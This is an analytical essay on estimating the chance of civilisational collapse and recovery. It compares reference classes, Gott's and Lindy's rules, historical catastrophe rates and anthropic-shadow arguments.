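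But survivors of a collapse would have an advantage over the Song. David Manheim, in another reply to MichaelA, argues that what held early inventors back was not knowing that progress in a given area was possible. People who lived among the ruins of power stations, or had only heard stories of flying machines, would know it was possible.

### How Rodriguez reaches 97%

Rodriguez starts with the first industrial revolution. If a farming world has the same chance of industrialising each year, and our own history was fairly typical, the average wait is about 10,000 years. If we were lucky, so that only one history in ten would have industrialised as early as ours did, the average is about 90,000 years. Rodriguez then divides these waits by a speed-up, because survivors would not start from nothing. The speed-up is the product of five guesses:

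- 0.5 to 1.5 for leftover machines and materials, set against depleted resources
- 1.1 to 2 for knowledge in books and surviving objects
- 1.1 to 3 for faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and simple medicine
- 5 to 10 for surviving institutions and values, including the scientific method
- 0.9 to 1 for any lasting hostility to technology

The product ranges from about 3 to 90. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years if the first industrial revolution was lucky.

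Most of the speed-up comes from the guess about institutions, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the overall speed-up factor ranges from about 0.5 to 9, so recovery might take almost twice as long as the first time. The ranges are also too narrow because Rodriguez divided only the average wait, which leaves out the variation around it. If the yearly chance is constant, one wait in twenty is more than three times the average.

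Rodriguez estimated the chance of recovery by comparing these times with the risk that a natural disaster would kill everyone first. The genus *Homo* has survived so long that its natural extinction risk is probably below one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, humanity would recover in 97 to 99.99% of cases. The record of *Homo sapiens* alone is much shorter, so the yearly risk could be as high as one in 14,000. With that risk and the longer recovery times, the chance of recovery falls to between 32 and 93%.

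This calculation assumes that humanity will always recover unless it goes extinct first, so it excludes the possibility that q is meant to measure. Rodriguez published the draft more than two years after writing it, with an opening warning that parts were probably substantially wrong and that permanent stagnation now seemed somewhat more likely, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

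In a comment on A Happier World's video, Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, calls unrecoverable collapse unlikely but says we can't rule it out. Belfield gives no percentage. Belfield thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's. This is a reason to care about collapse even if q is tiny.

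### Fuel, metal and a second attempt

The first industrial revolution used coal from shallow seams, and miners have since emptied many of them. Electricity from wind and water could replace some of that energy, but smelting metal, making glass and producing cement need intense heat. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* reports the view of Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding technology after a disaster. Dartnell says that people could "maybe" industrialise without fossil fuels, but that it would be extremely difficult, and that the best chance might be to burn wood for heat and use renewable sources for electricity.

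Rodriguez, whose research Dartnell supervised, is more hopeful. A single surface mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what all of Great Britain produced in 1850, so plenty of coal remains close to the surface. It is less clear that people could dig it out with simple tools, because miners in Wyoming remove the rock above it with some of the largest machines ever built. The supply also shrinks every year. According to A Happier World's summary, MacAskill argues that closing coal mines now would leave some easily reached fuel for anyone who had to start again.

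Charcoal could replace some of the coal. It burns hot, and ironworks in Brazil still use it, but producing it takes a lot of land. If a hectare of managed woodland yields about a tonne of charcoal a year, matching Britain's coal output in 1850 would take around 500,000 square kilometres, more than twice the area of Great Britain. Because a crowded island couldn't spare that much land, a second industrial revolution would probably be slower and begin somewhere else, such as a forested continent with a small population.

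Metals are less of a problem, at least at first. Miners have dug up the best ores, but most of the metal is now in buildings, vehicles and pipes, often in a purer form than any ore. Survivors could melt it down with fairly simple furnaces. Scrap rusts and scatters over the centuries, though, so it would help a quick recovery much more than a slow one. Sulphur would be harder to get. Rodriguez notes that most of the easily reached volcanic deposits are gone, so people would have to extract it from pyrite, which takes more chemistry.

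Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or a few times, but is much less sure about many times. If each collapse leaves fewer resources for rebuilding, q would rise each time and exp(−cqt) would overstate the chance of survival. Suppose q is 1% for the first collapse and doubles with each one after that. The chance of recovering from all of the first seven is then 18%, compared with 93% if q stays at 1%.

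### Recovering without neighbours

Past recoveries usually drew on people the collapse had not reached. The Greeks got their alphabet from Phoenicia, and the Polar Inuit relearned the kayak from visitors. Even with such help, recovery could be slow. According to *A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations*, it took centuries after the western Roman Empire fell, although Frankish kings, the Holy Roman Empire and the Muslim world all tried to build on what was left. Stephen Davies concludes in *From Regions to the World* that recovery would be unlikely if a crisis caused today's single world civilisation to collapse.

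The best evidence against this comes from the Americas, where people developed farming, cities and writing with no known help from Europe or Asia. Neighbours are therefore not essential for getting that far. But the Americas had not industrialised by the time Europeans arrived, so their history doesn't show whether a society could industrialise without such help. Survivors might learn some of what a neighbour could teach them from books and ruins, though Fogbank showed the limits of this. A general collapse might also spare a few industrial regions. Humanity would then still have a technological civilisation, under the definition used here, and the rest of the world could learn from it.

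Population could be another obstacle to recovery. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites two papers, one by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears and the other by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, that question whether numbers would eventually return if 1% of humanity survived, as is often assumed. The rapid population growth of the past few centuries was unusual, and nothing guarantees that it would resume. Geruso and Spears also argue that technological progress depends on having enough people to produce new ideas.

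Losing 99% of today's population would leave about 80 million people, roughly as many as were alive in 2500 BC. Growing back to eight billion would take about 460 years at 1% a year, or 4,600 years at 0.1%. Rodriguez expects fairly fast growth, because survivors who knew about germs and clean water would lose fewer children than early farmers did. Europe regained its population two centuries after the Black Death, which suggests that farming societies recover their numbers. Low birth rates in rich countries today are weak evidence about people who would have neither pensions nor reliable contraception. Rebuilding industry probably wouldn't require eight billion people, since the world had fewer than a billion when industry began.

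### A simulation of collapse and restart

The simulation by Blanco and colleagues combines several of these ideas. Civilisation begins with a stock of resources and uses up a fixed amount each year, while its technology grows steadily. It collapses when the stock runs out, or at random at the yearly hazard h. It then loses some of its technology and any remaining resources. After a dormant period, it restarts with a fraction of its original stock. The team counted civilisation as active whenever it had resources.

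They ran the model 200 times over 1,000 years for each of the ten futures, with small random changes to most of the starting values. Six of the ten show the range of results:

| Scenario | Starting stock | Used per year | Years dormant | Stock at restart | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of Eden | 2,700 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 20 | 80% | 99% |
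| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 70 | 35% | 91% |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 70 | 35% | 87% |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 60 | 20% | 57% |
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 100 | 10% | 38% |

One can reproduce the lowest figure by hand. In Living with the Land, a stock of 600 units, used at 2.5 a year, lasts 240 years. Civilisation is then dormant for 100 years and restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years. It completes six of these 124-year cycles before the simulation ends, so it is active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years out of 1,000, or 38%. This overstates the long-run share, because the first 240 years use up a stock that never fully returns. Over 10,000 years, the active share would fall to about 21%.

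Out of Eden's perfect score follows just as directly from the inputs, because the scenario uses no resources and has no random hazard, so it cannot collapse. As with the hazard, Blanco and colleagues assumed the values for collapse and recovery instead of measuring them. They based these values partly on the assumption that different forms of government recover differently. They also made some surprising choices, such as having Living with the Land, a low-impact society that respects ecological limits, use up resources faster than any other scenario.

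The team also varied one input at a time to see which mattered most. In most of the scenarios that collapse, how fast civilisation used resources and how much of the stock it had after a restart had the largest effects. The random hazard mattered most in the high-risk scenario called Sword of Damocles. Blanco and colleagues infer that using fewer resources may do at least as much to prevent collapse as reducing the risk of disasters. They also suggest seed vaults and "recovery kits" of essential knowledge to help civilisation restart with more resources.

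These conclusions follow from how the model works. Resources never renew while civilisation is active, so any society that uses them must eventually run out. The ranking also depends on the ranges the team tried, which for resource use spanned a factor of 25. The amount of technology that survives a collapse had almost no effect on any result, because technology in the model does not help people find resources, avoid disasters or rebuild. Rodriguez and Manheim assume the opposite, and the simulation does not test which assumption is right.

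When MichaelA proposed a different model of recovery in 2020, commenter Michael Wiebe objected that its results would depend almost entirely on its assumptions. MichaelA accepted that the uncertainty would stay very large, but thought a model could still show which disagreements mattered most. The simulation by Blanco and colleagues is useful in this way because it shows, for example, that the length of the dormant period can matter less than what people have left when it ends.

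The model assumes that civilisation always restarts after a set delay, so it leaves out unrecoverable collapse. Including even a small chance of one would change the long-run results. In the scenario called Big Brother is Watching, civilisation collapses nearly ten times in 1,000 years. If 1% of those collapses were unrecoverable, civilisation would have about a 90% chance of avoiding one for 1,000 years. At the same rate of collapse, its chance of avoiding one for 10,000 years would be about 37%.

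## Estimating a rate for one civilisation that has not ended

Blanco and colleagues had to assume a rate of collapse because no industrial civilisation has ended. Estimating a rate from history requires choosing a reference class, the group of past cases to count, and several are possible. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An insurer faces it with a 60-year-old marathon runner who smokes, because runners, smokers and 60-year-olds die at different rates.

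Today's civilisation could be compared with empires, which have ended many times. Ciliberti's 168 lifespans imply a hazard of 0.34% a year, with a margin of error of only about 15% of that rate if the cases are independent and the hazard is constant. Three other records contain no worldwide ending: about 250 years of industry, about 5,000 years of cities, and at least 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*.

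### What a record without endings can rule out

A record with no endings does not mean that there is no risk, since a bridge that opened last week has a perfect record too. It does make high risks implausible. If the hazard is a constant h, the chance of no ending in T years is exp(−hT), which gets smaller as h rises. Setting that chance at 5% gives

exp(−hT) = 0.05, so hT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and h ≈ 3/T

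If the annual hazard were constant and above 3/T, a record of T years would have had less than a 5% chance of staying unbroken, so 3/T is the 95% upper bound on the hazard. That bound is 1.2% a year for industry (T = 250), 0.06% for cities (T = 5,000) and 0.0015% for *Homo sapiens* (T = 200,000).

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied this reasoning to our species with other thresholds. A 10% threshold gives a bound of one in 87,000 a year, and a threshold of one in a million gives the bound of one in 14,000 that Rodriguez used. They also showed that if the hazard has varied, the bound applies to its average over the whole period. This matters for industrial civilisation, because a low risk before 1945 could keep the average low even if the risk has been much higher since.

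Two and a half centuries of industry put a bound on the yearly hazard but do not provide an estimate of it. They are compatible with a hazard of 1.2% a year, which would give industry a 0.0006% chance of lasting another thousand years, and with a hazard of 0.001% a year, which would give it a 99% chance.

### From a bound to an estimate

Getting a single probability requires a prior, which is a judgment of how likely each possible hazard was before anyone looked at the record. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every hazard between zero and some maximum K as equally likely. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows what follows. Averaging exp(−hT) over all those hazards gives the overall chance of surviving T years:

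(1 − exp(−KT)) / (KT)

Once KT is large, this is very close to 1/(KT). The chance of surviving T + t years is likewise 1/(K(T + t)). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of lasting t more years after surviving T:

T / (T + t)

The maximum K cancels out, so nobody has to choose it. For industry and a further thousand years, the formula gives 250/1,250, or 20%.

| Record | Years without an ending | Upper bound on yearly hazard | Chance of 100 more years | 1,000 more | 10,000 more |
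|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 250 | 1.2% | 71% | 20% | 2% |
| Cities | 5,000 | 0.06% | 98% | 83% | 33% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 0.0015% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% |

Treating global civilisation as one of Ciliberti's empires gives it a 71% chance of surviving a century, a 3.5% chance of surviving a thousand years and practically no chance of surviving ten thousand. The choice of reference class matters fairly little over a century, but over a thousand years it can change the answer from near-certain failure to near-certain survival.

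The estimate also depends on the prior. A uniform prior gives an estimated hazard for next year of about 1/T, or 0.4% for industry. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) uses another published formula for records without failures, 1/(3T), which gives 0.13%. The upper bound of 1.2%, from the same record, is nine times as high.

*Contact Inequality* shows how much a prior can affect the result. It estimates the average lifetime of technological civilisations from the single fact that ours has lasted this long. The calculation needs a cap on that average, and the expected value is about a third of the cap. With the same evidence, a cap of a million years gives roughly 330,000 years, and a cap of a billion gives roughly 330 million.

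A uniform prior also allows hazards arbitrarily close to zero. If some risk can't be removed, the chance of survival is lower. A minimum hazard of 0.1% a year multiplies the result by exp(−0.001t), which lowers the chance that cities survive another thousand years from 83% to 31%.

### Gott's random moment and Lindy's law

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same formula without mentioning hazards. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, he reasoned that his visit came at no special time, so there was a 50% chance that it was in the middle half of the Wall's life. The Wall was eight years old, so if he was in that middle half, it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. The Wall fell 20 years later, and Gott published the method in 1993.

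If an observer arrives at a random moment in something's life, the chance that no more than a fraction X of that life has passed is X. The future is at least Y times as long as the past if no more than 1/(1 + Y) of the life has passed, which has probability 1/(1 + Y). If the past has lasted T, setting Y to t/T gives a probability of T/(T + t) that the future will last at least t.

Gott usually gives a 95% range for the time remaining, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For industry, that is between about 6 and 9,750 more years. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott reports a test on the 313 heads of state and government who were in power when the 1993 paper came out. The range was right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case undecided.

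Lindy's law is the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. Ord points out that people use the name for two incompatible claims. If the median remaining life equals the present age, T, the chance of lasting t more years is T/(T + t). If the average remaining life equals the present age, the chance is that fraction squared. For industry, which is about 250 years old, the chance of lasting another thousand years is 20% under the first claim and 4% under the second. For cities, which are about 5,000 years old, it is 83% or 69%. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies a version based on the average to detectable signs of alien technology, but assumes the relationship without testing it.

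Ord shows that the Lindy effect doesn't require things to become sturdier with age, though writers often explain it that way. As in the mixed group of fragile and sturdy states, long survival can be evidence that something was sturdy from the start. The effect can occur even when the hazard rises with age. If industry's hazard grows in proportion to its age, and we are uncertain how fast, the chance of another thousand years is again 4%. The world could become more fragile every year, as Manheim suspects, while our estimate of its remaining life kept growing. The effect disappears only if the hazard grows exponentially or faster.

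The main objection to both arguments is that they leave out what we know about why things end. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves complained that using Gott's rule means dismissing the work of collecting evidence about a thing and explaining how it behaves. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008), a later paper with almost the same title, adds that the random-moment argument holds only while we don't know the thing's age. Once we do, the forecast depends on what we already believed about how long such things last.

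Caves tested Gott's rule with dogs owned by colleagues. Six of the 24 dogs were over ten years old, and the rule seemed to give each of those six an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it would die before then, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, arguing that the rule applies to a random dog and not to one picked for being old. By 2008 all six had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

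Ord explains that Gott's rule is well calibrated but often inaccurate. If someone applied it to every dog on every day of its life, half the predictions would be too long and half too short, but they would be far too short for puppies and far too long for old dogs. We can't tell from industrial civilisation's age alone whether it is near the start of its life.

Gott accepts that other evidence can improve a forecast, and gives Bill Clinton's presidency as an example. In May 1993, 127 days into Clinton's first term, the rule predicted that his presidency would last between 3 and 4,953 more days. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed this range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limit of two terms and the chances of re-election, death and resignation narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the forecast date. The upper bound fell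 most because of the two-term limit, which would end his presidency however long he had already served when the forecast was made.

Caves would use Gott's rule only when nobody can identify any relevant timescale. Gott replies that we have no lifespans for other intelligent species, so the rule may be the best we can do for humanity's future. That defence is reasonable when we know almost nothing about a question, but for industry we know a good deal about fuel reserves, the frequency of solar storms and the number of nuclear weapons. It is therefore better to start with T/(T + t) and revise the estimate using that evidence.

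### Three records, three kinds of ending

The figures for industry, cities and *Homo sapiens* apply to different events. *Extinction of the human species* explains that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across every environment we live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. If a disaster left a hundred million people farming with hand tools, the record of *Homo sapiens* would continue unbroken, and the record of cities might too if some of those people lived in towns of any size. The record of industry would have ended, even if industry later returned.

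Industry can't outlast the species that runs it, and it would be very unlikely to survive without cities. If the 83% and 99.5% estimates are sound, they are therefore best read as upper limits on industry's chance of survival.

The record of cities has another weakness. For most of those 5,000 years, cities in Mexico, China and the Mediterranean had little or no contact with one another, so losing them all would have required several separate disasters. The record is therefore good evidence that unconnected urban societies rarely fail together, but much weaker evidence about the survival of a single connected system.

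The starting date of a record is also a choice. One could argue that the relevant period began in 1945, with the first nuclear weapons. The record is then 81 years without an ending, which gives an upper bound on the rate of 3.7% a year and a 7.5% chance of lasting another thousand years.

### Which past is comparable

Baum, who studies global catastrophes, thinks we can learn little about modern civilisation from 200,000 years of human survival. Risk depends on the hazard (here the dangerous event itself, not a yearly rate), exposure (who is in its path) and vulnerability (how badly it harms them). Since our species appeared, the rate of asteroid impacts has hardly changed, but exposure and vulnerability have changed enormously.

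Solar storms are the clearest case of a natural event that technology has made more dangerous. A storm in 1859 disrupted telegraphs, and estimates of how often storms of that size occur range from once a century to once every 500 years. Foragers must have lived through hundreds of them without harm, but today one could damage power networks, satellites and pipelines.

Volcanoes are similar. People survived at least four super-eruptions in the past 100,000 years, including Toba, in Indonesia, about 75,000 years ago. But in 2010 an Icelandic eruption less than a thousandth as large as a super-eruption stopped air travel across northern Europe. A moderate eruption near Taiwan or the Strait of Malacca could interrupt the supply of computer chips or close a major shipping route.

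Some dangers have become smaller. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the large asteroids that pass near Earth, and doctors can treat diseases that once killed most of their victims. So although Baum's argument shows that the long record is not enough to prove the risk is low, it doesn't show that the risk is high.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues claim less than Baum's criticism might suggest. Their bound covers only extinction from natural causes, and they say no similar guarantee exists for risks our ancestors never faced. They also accept that modern transport could spread a natural disease further than before. Their bound holds up fairly well for extinction by asteroid or volcano. Baum's criticism is much stronger when applied to collapse, because foragers had no industry to lose.

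To find a more suitable period, Florian Jehn asks when societies became as complex as ours. Peter Turchin and colleagues had used Seshat to score societies in 30 regions on nine measures, including territory, the size of the capital, and the use of writing and money. The measures rise together so closely that one combined score accounts for 76% of the variation between societies. In most regions this score had levelled off by about AD 1, although Upper Egypt reached a high level some 3,000 years earlier. Jehn concludes that roughly the last 2,000 years are a reasonable guide for much of the world. There was no worldwide ending in that time, so the upper bound on the rate is 0.15% a year and the chance of surviving another thousand years is 67%.

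Turchin's data stop at the industrial revolution, so Jehn assumes that modern societies would score about as high as the most complex earlier ones, and admits that this is a large assumption. The levelling off may also come partly from the measures, because a society that already has writing and money can't gain those points again. The score covers how people are organised but leaves out what they depend on, such as modern Germany's need for electricity to feed itself, which Rome didn't have even though it too had officials, coins and a capital.

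Jehn argues more modestly, and more convincingly, that some problems, such as getting rival groups to cooperate, recur in every complex society. The last 2,000 years may well show how governments fail, but they are a poor guide to how power grids fail. Anyone estimating a rate from that period must also decide whether to count the whole world as one civilisation, which has not ended, or to count its separate societies, many of which have.

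In *The Case for Technosignatures*, Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) reject the use of Earth's past to estimate how long technology lasts. They argue that its lifetime has no upper limit in principle, whereas astronomers often assume it is brief because technology has existed on Earth for such a short time. People with technology can do things no earlier species could, such as deflecting asteroids, stopping pandemics and living on other worlds. They might also rebuild after a collapse, since what humans have developed once they could develop again.

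Wright and colleagues are partly asking how long signs of technology remain detectable from far away, which is different from how long a civilisation survives. Solar panels on an airless moon, for example, might stay detectable for hundreds of millions of years after their builders died out. If technology is too new for the past to show that it will be brief, the past can't show that it will last either. Technology has brought new dangers, such as nuclear weapons, as well as new protections, such as asteroid deflection. The argument therefore supports wider uncertainty about a civilisation's lifetime but not a higher estimate of it.

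A better average would not solve the problem either. Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, are sceptical of averaging lifetimes at all. If nine civilisations last a century each and one lasts a million years, the average is about 100,000 years, which is far from the lifetime of any of the ten.

### Counting catastrophes by size

Another approach is to count smaller disasters and see how much rarer the worse ones are. Machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt did this in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, using lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Since 1500, 11 events have killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about a 2% chance per year. Events that killed at least 10% were about a tenth as common, or 0.2% per year. Between those levels, the rate is roughly inversely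 proportional to the share of people killed.

Eleven events are enough for a rough rate. If they were independent, the true rate could be from about 1.1 to 3.8% a year. They were probably not fully independent, since famine, disease and war often came together. The lists also contain far more catastrophes between 1850 and 1950 than before, which Steinhardt suspects is because earlier ones went unrecorded. There have been few since about 1960.

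Extending the pattern to worse events is risky. It would give a yearly chance of 0.04% for the death of half of humanity and 0.02% for the death of everyone. But a 0.02% yearly chance of extinction means an average wait of 5,000 years, and our species has survived 40 times that long. The pattern must fail somewhere between the death of a tenth of humanity and the death of everyone. Nobody knows where, and a forecast of collapse depends on the rates in that range.

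Death tolls are also an uncertain guide to collapse. Europe's states survived the Black Death, but a long failure of the world's power grids could stop industry before it had killed nearly as many people.

Steinhardt argues that old rates are still relevant despite modern technology because they help to identify what is new. People have invented many technologies without causing a catastrophe of this size, so novelty alone is a weak reason for alarm. A technology is more worrying if it shares features with things that killed people in the past, such as copying itself like a disease or acting in coordinated groups like an army. Steinhardt puts engineered pathogens and AI in this category, and adds nuclear weapons because their effects resemble those of a large natural disaster. This comparison is useful for deciding which risks to study, but it doesn't give their rates.

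### Adding up the causes

One could instead estimate a rate for each kind of disaster, by multiplying how often it happens by the chance that it would end industry worldwide, and then add up the rates. This uses knowledge about each kind of disaster that Gott's rule leaves out.

For most natural disasters, we know the yearly chance of the event much better than the chance that it would end civilisation. A solar storm like that of 1859 has a yearly chance of between 0.2% and 1%, a fivefold range. Baum finds that studies of these storms mostly estimate economic damage, and that none has explicitly examined whether one could cause civilisation to collapse. Storms would add at most 0.001% a year to the total risk if one in a thousand ended industry, but up to 0.1% if one in ten did. That higher figure alone exceeds the upper bound from 5,000 years of cities.

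For deliberate destruction, both numbers are guesses. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models a world in which E people or groups are each able to end civilisation and each has a yearly chance P of doing so. The chance that civilisation lasts y years is

(1 − P)^(Ey)

and it has an even chance of ending within about 0.7/(E × P) years.

To estimate E, the number of people who could release a future biological weapon, Sotos counted everyone who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. If P, the chance per year that each of them releases such a weapon, is one in ten million, civilisation has an even chance of ending within 39 years. If P is one in a billion, the period is about 3,900 years. Nobody has measured P, and no survey could reliably detect a one in a billion chance.

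E is doubtful too, because someone who publishes papers on genetics can't necessarily make a weapon and spread it worldwide. The model also assumes that any attack would succeed completely. Its most useful result is that, for the same P, the expected lifetime is a thousand times shorter if a thousand times as many people have this power.

Other researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites an informal survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median answer was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, or about 0.02% a year. The median for a natural pandemic was 0.05% over the same period. The paper calls its estimates rough guesses and notes that the people surveyed had no training in making such forecasts.

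A list of causes can also omit dangers that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore preferred to use humanity's total survival time, which covers unknown natural risks as well as known ones. However, a long survival record doesn't cover new dangers, whereas a list of causes can include those that people have identified.

### Weighting several classes

Someone who can't choose between reference classes can use several. The method is to give each a weight that reflects how well it seems to fit, with the weights adding up to one, and then average the chances of survival:

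chance of lasting t years = w₁S₁(t) + w₂S₂(t) + w₃S₃(t)

When the hazard is uncertain, the chance of survival is the average of the chances under each possible hazard, weighted by how likely each hazard is. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year. The chance of lasting a thousand years is close to zero at the higher hazard and 90% at the lower one, so the overall chance is about 45%. Averaging the hazards first gives about 0.5% a year, which wrongly implies a 0.6% chance. Ord's derivation of the Lindy effect also averages survival curves rather than hazards.

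The next table applies this to empires, industry and cities.

| Weights (empires / industry / cities) | Chance of 100 more years | 1,000 more | 10,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 74% | 16% | 4% |
| Equal thirds | 80% | 36% | 12% |
| 5% / 15% / 80% | 93% | 70% | 27% |

Someone who thinks global civilisation resembles an empire can estimate a 16% chance that it survives the next thousand years, while someone who thinks it resembles urban life in general can estimate 70%, even if they agree on every date and formula. Most of the difference comes from the weights they give these comparisons, which neither took from the data.

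The table leaves out *Homo sapiens* because its record concerns extinction. Giving it half the total weight and splitting the rest equally would raise the chance of surviving a thousand years from 36% to 68%, but only because the average would then include a much less likely kind of ending.

A reference class deserves more weight if its cases ended in the way we are trying to predict and if the same causes still operate. Empires meet neither condition well, since many ended through conquest or a change of rulers. Industry fits best, but it provides only a single short record, so an estimate based on it depends heavily on the prior. Cities provide a longer record, but of a less relevant event.

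Evidence can also change the weights, though only slowly. Someone in 1776 might have thought it equally likely that industrial civilisation would prove as short-lived as an empire or as durable as cities. An empire with a constant hazard of 0.34% a year has a 43% chance of lasting 250 years. Cities, which were then about 4,750 years old, had a 95% chance of lasting another 250. Industry's survival since then should raise the probability that it is as durable as cities from 50% to about 69%, provided that our own survival is fair evidence. That probability would reach 95% only if industry lasted until about 2720.

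## Whether our own survival distorts the evidence

If humanity had died out in 1850, nobody would be here today to discover it. This creates an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because some histories leave no observers. If this bias matters, the 250 years that industrial society has lasted, and every other unbroken record of human survival, may be weaker evidence than they seem.

Our survival may distort the evidence about disasters that sterilise whole planets. However common they are, anyone who asks about them lives on a planet that has escaped, so the nearly four billion years that life has lasted on Earth may not show that they are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that our survival doesn't even rule out disasters that sterilise a typical region of space every 10,000 years, because Earth might have been extremely lucky.

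### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculated how large this bias might be. Suppose that a catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, had a probability P of happening during some past period, and that it would have killed everyone with probability Q. (The paper uses Q for the chance of survival, so its formula looks different but gives the same results.) People exist today if there was no catastrophe, which has probability 1 − P, or if there was one and they survived it, which has probability P(1 − Q). These add up to 1 − PQ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that people exist, is

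P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

Survivors who rely on their own past would therefore underestimate P by a factor of

(1 − PQ) / (1 − Q)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.9, the factor is 0.55/0.1, or 5.5. Counting planets gives the same result. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on only 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets that had no eruption, so 550 planets still have people. Only 50 of those 550, or 9.1%, have an eruption in their past, which is 5.5 times lower than the 50% among all the planets.

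As Q approaches one, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone. They call the unobservable part of the past the anthropic shadow. For example, geologists have found no crater less than a million years old that was made by a 100 km asteroid. On this view, that is not evidence that such impacts are rare, because nobody would be alive to look for the crater if one had happened.

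Evidence that doesn't depend on our having survived can avoid this problem. Astronomers can count asteroids directly, for instance, or look for exploding stars in other galaxies. Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets. If sterilising disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached their region. Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such disasters happen less than once per billion years in any one place. This bound doesn't cover disasters that people cause or that leave survivors, so it doesn't help estimate the risk of collapse.

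### Why the bias may cancel out

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it is the wrong calculation for our situation. Someone who already knows that P is 50% should expect survivors to find unusually few eruptions in their past, about one for every eleven periods. We instead know roughly how many eruptions there were and want to estimate P.

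Suppose that people have survived n periods and found traces of k eruptions. The probability of that record is

C × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × (1 − Q)^k

where C is the number of ways to arrange k eruptions among n periods. Without its last term, this is the ordinary formula for getting k heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The last term is the chance that people survived all k eruptions. It does not contain P, so it can't favour one value of P over another, and the best estimate of P is still k/n. With one eruption in eleven periods, the record is about 72 times as likely if P is 1/11 as if P is 1/2, however deadly eruptions are. Ćirković and colleagues give the same formula later in their paper but do not draw this conclusion.

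Survivors tend to have had few eruptions in their past, which by itself suggests that the true rate is higher than the one they observe. But a low true rate also makes long survival more likely, and this cancels the first effect. The figure of 5.5 includes only the first effect.

Thomas also imagines an observer called Jill, who studies Earth's history from Mars, where nothing threatens anyone. Jill could have watched everyone on Earth die, so no selection effect applies, and Jill can estimate the rate of eruptions in the ordinary way. Jack, on Earth, knows the same history. They differ only in location, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

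Survivorship bias is a problem in other cases. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet, she learns almost nothing from the fact that none has died of a heart attack. She would learn a great deal if she picked ten young people at random and all of them reached 100. Lists of ancient states are more like the first sample, because researchers can list only states that left traces. On Thomas's analysis, our own survival is more like the second.

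### A safe world and a dangerous world

Thomas's argument depends on treating our own existence as evidence. Suppose the chance that everyone dies over some long period is 10% in a safe world and 90% in a dangerous one. We start out thinking our world is equally likely to be either, then learn that people have survived.

If ours is the only inhabited world, survival was nine times as likely in the safe case, so the probability that our world is safe rises from 50% to 90%. It would stay at 50% only if we treated our existence as certain in both cases, on the grounds that we couldn't have observed anything else.

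*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) shows why we shouldn't ignore our own survival as evidence, using a game of Russian roulette with two guns. On average, one gun fires once in 1,000 trigger pulls and the other fires 999 times. A player picks a gun at random, survives the first round and has to play a second. At the start of the game, someone who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while someone who plans to switch has about a 0.1% chance. If surviving the first round were no evidence about which gun the player had picked, switching would make no difference.

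The answer is less clear if there are many inhabited worlds, either all safe or all dangerous. Out of 1,000 worlds, people would survive on about 900 in the first case and 100 in the second. Somebody survives either way, so that fact alone is no longer evidence. What matters is how likely we were to be among the survivors, which depends on the group of people we compare ourselves with. If every world has as many people before the danger as it has afterwards when they survive, the results are as follows:

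| Assumption | Probability that our world is safe, given that we survived |
|---|---|
| There is only one inhabited world | 90% |
| There are many, and we could have been anyone, before or after the danger | 84% |
| The same, but we also favour theories on which more people exist | 90% |
| There are many, and we could only have been people living after the danger | 50% |

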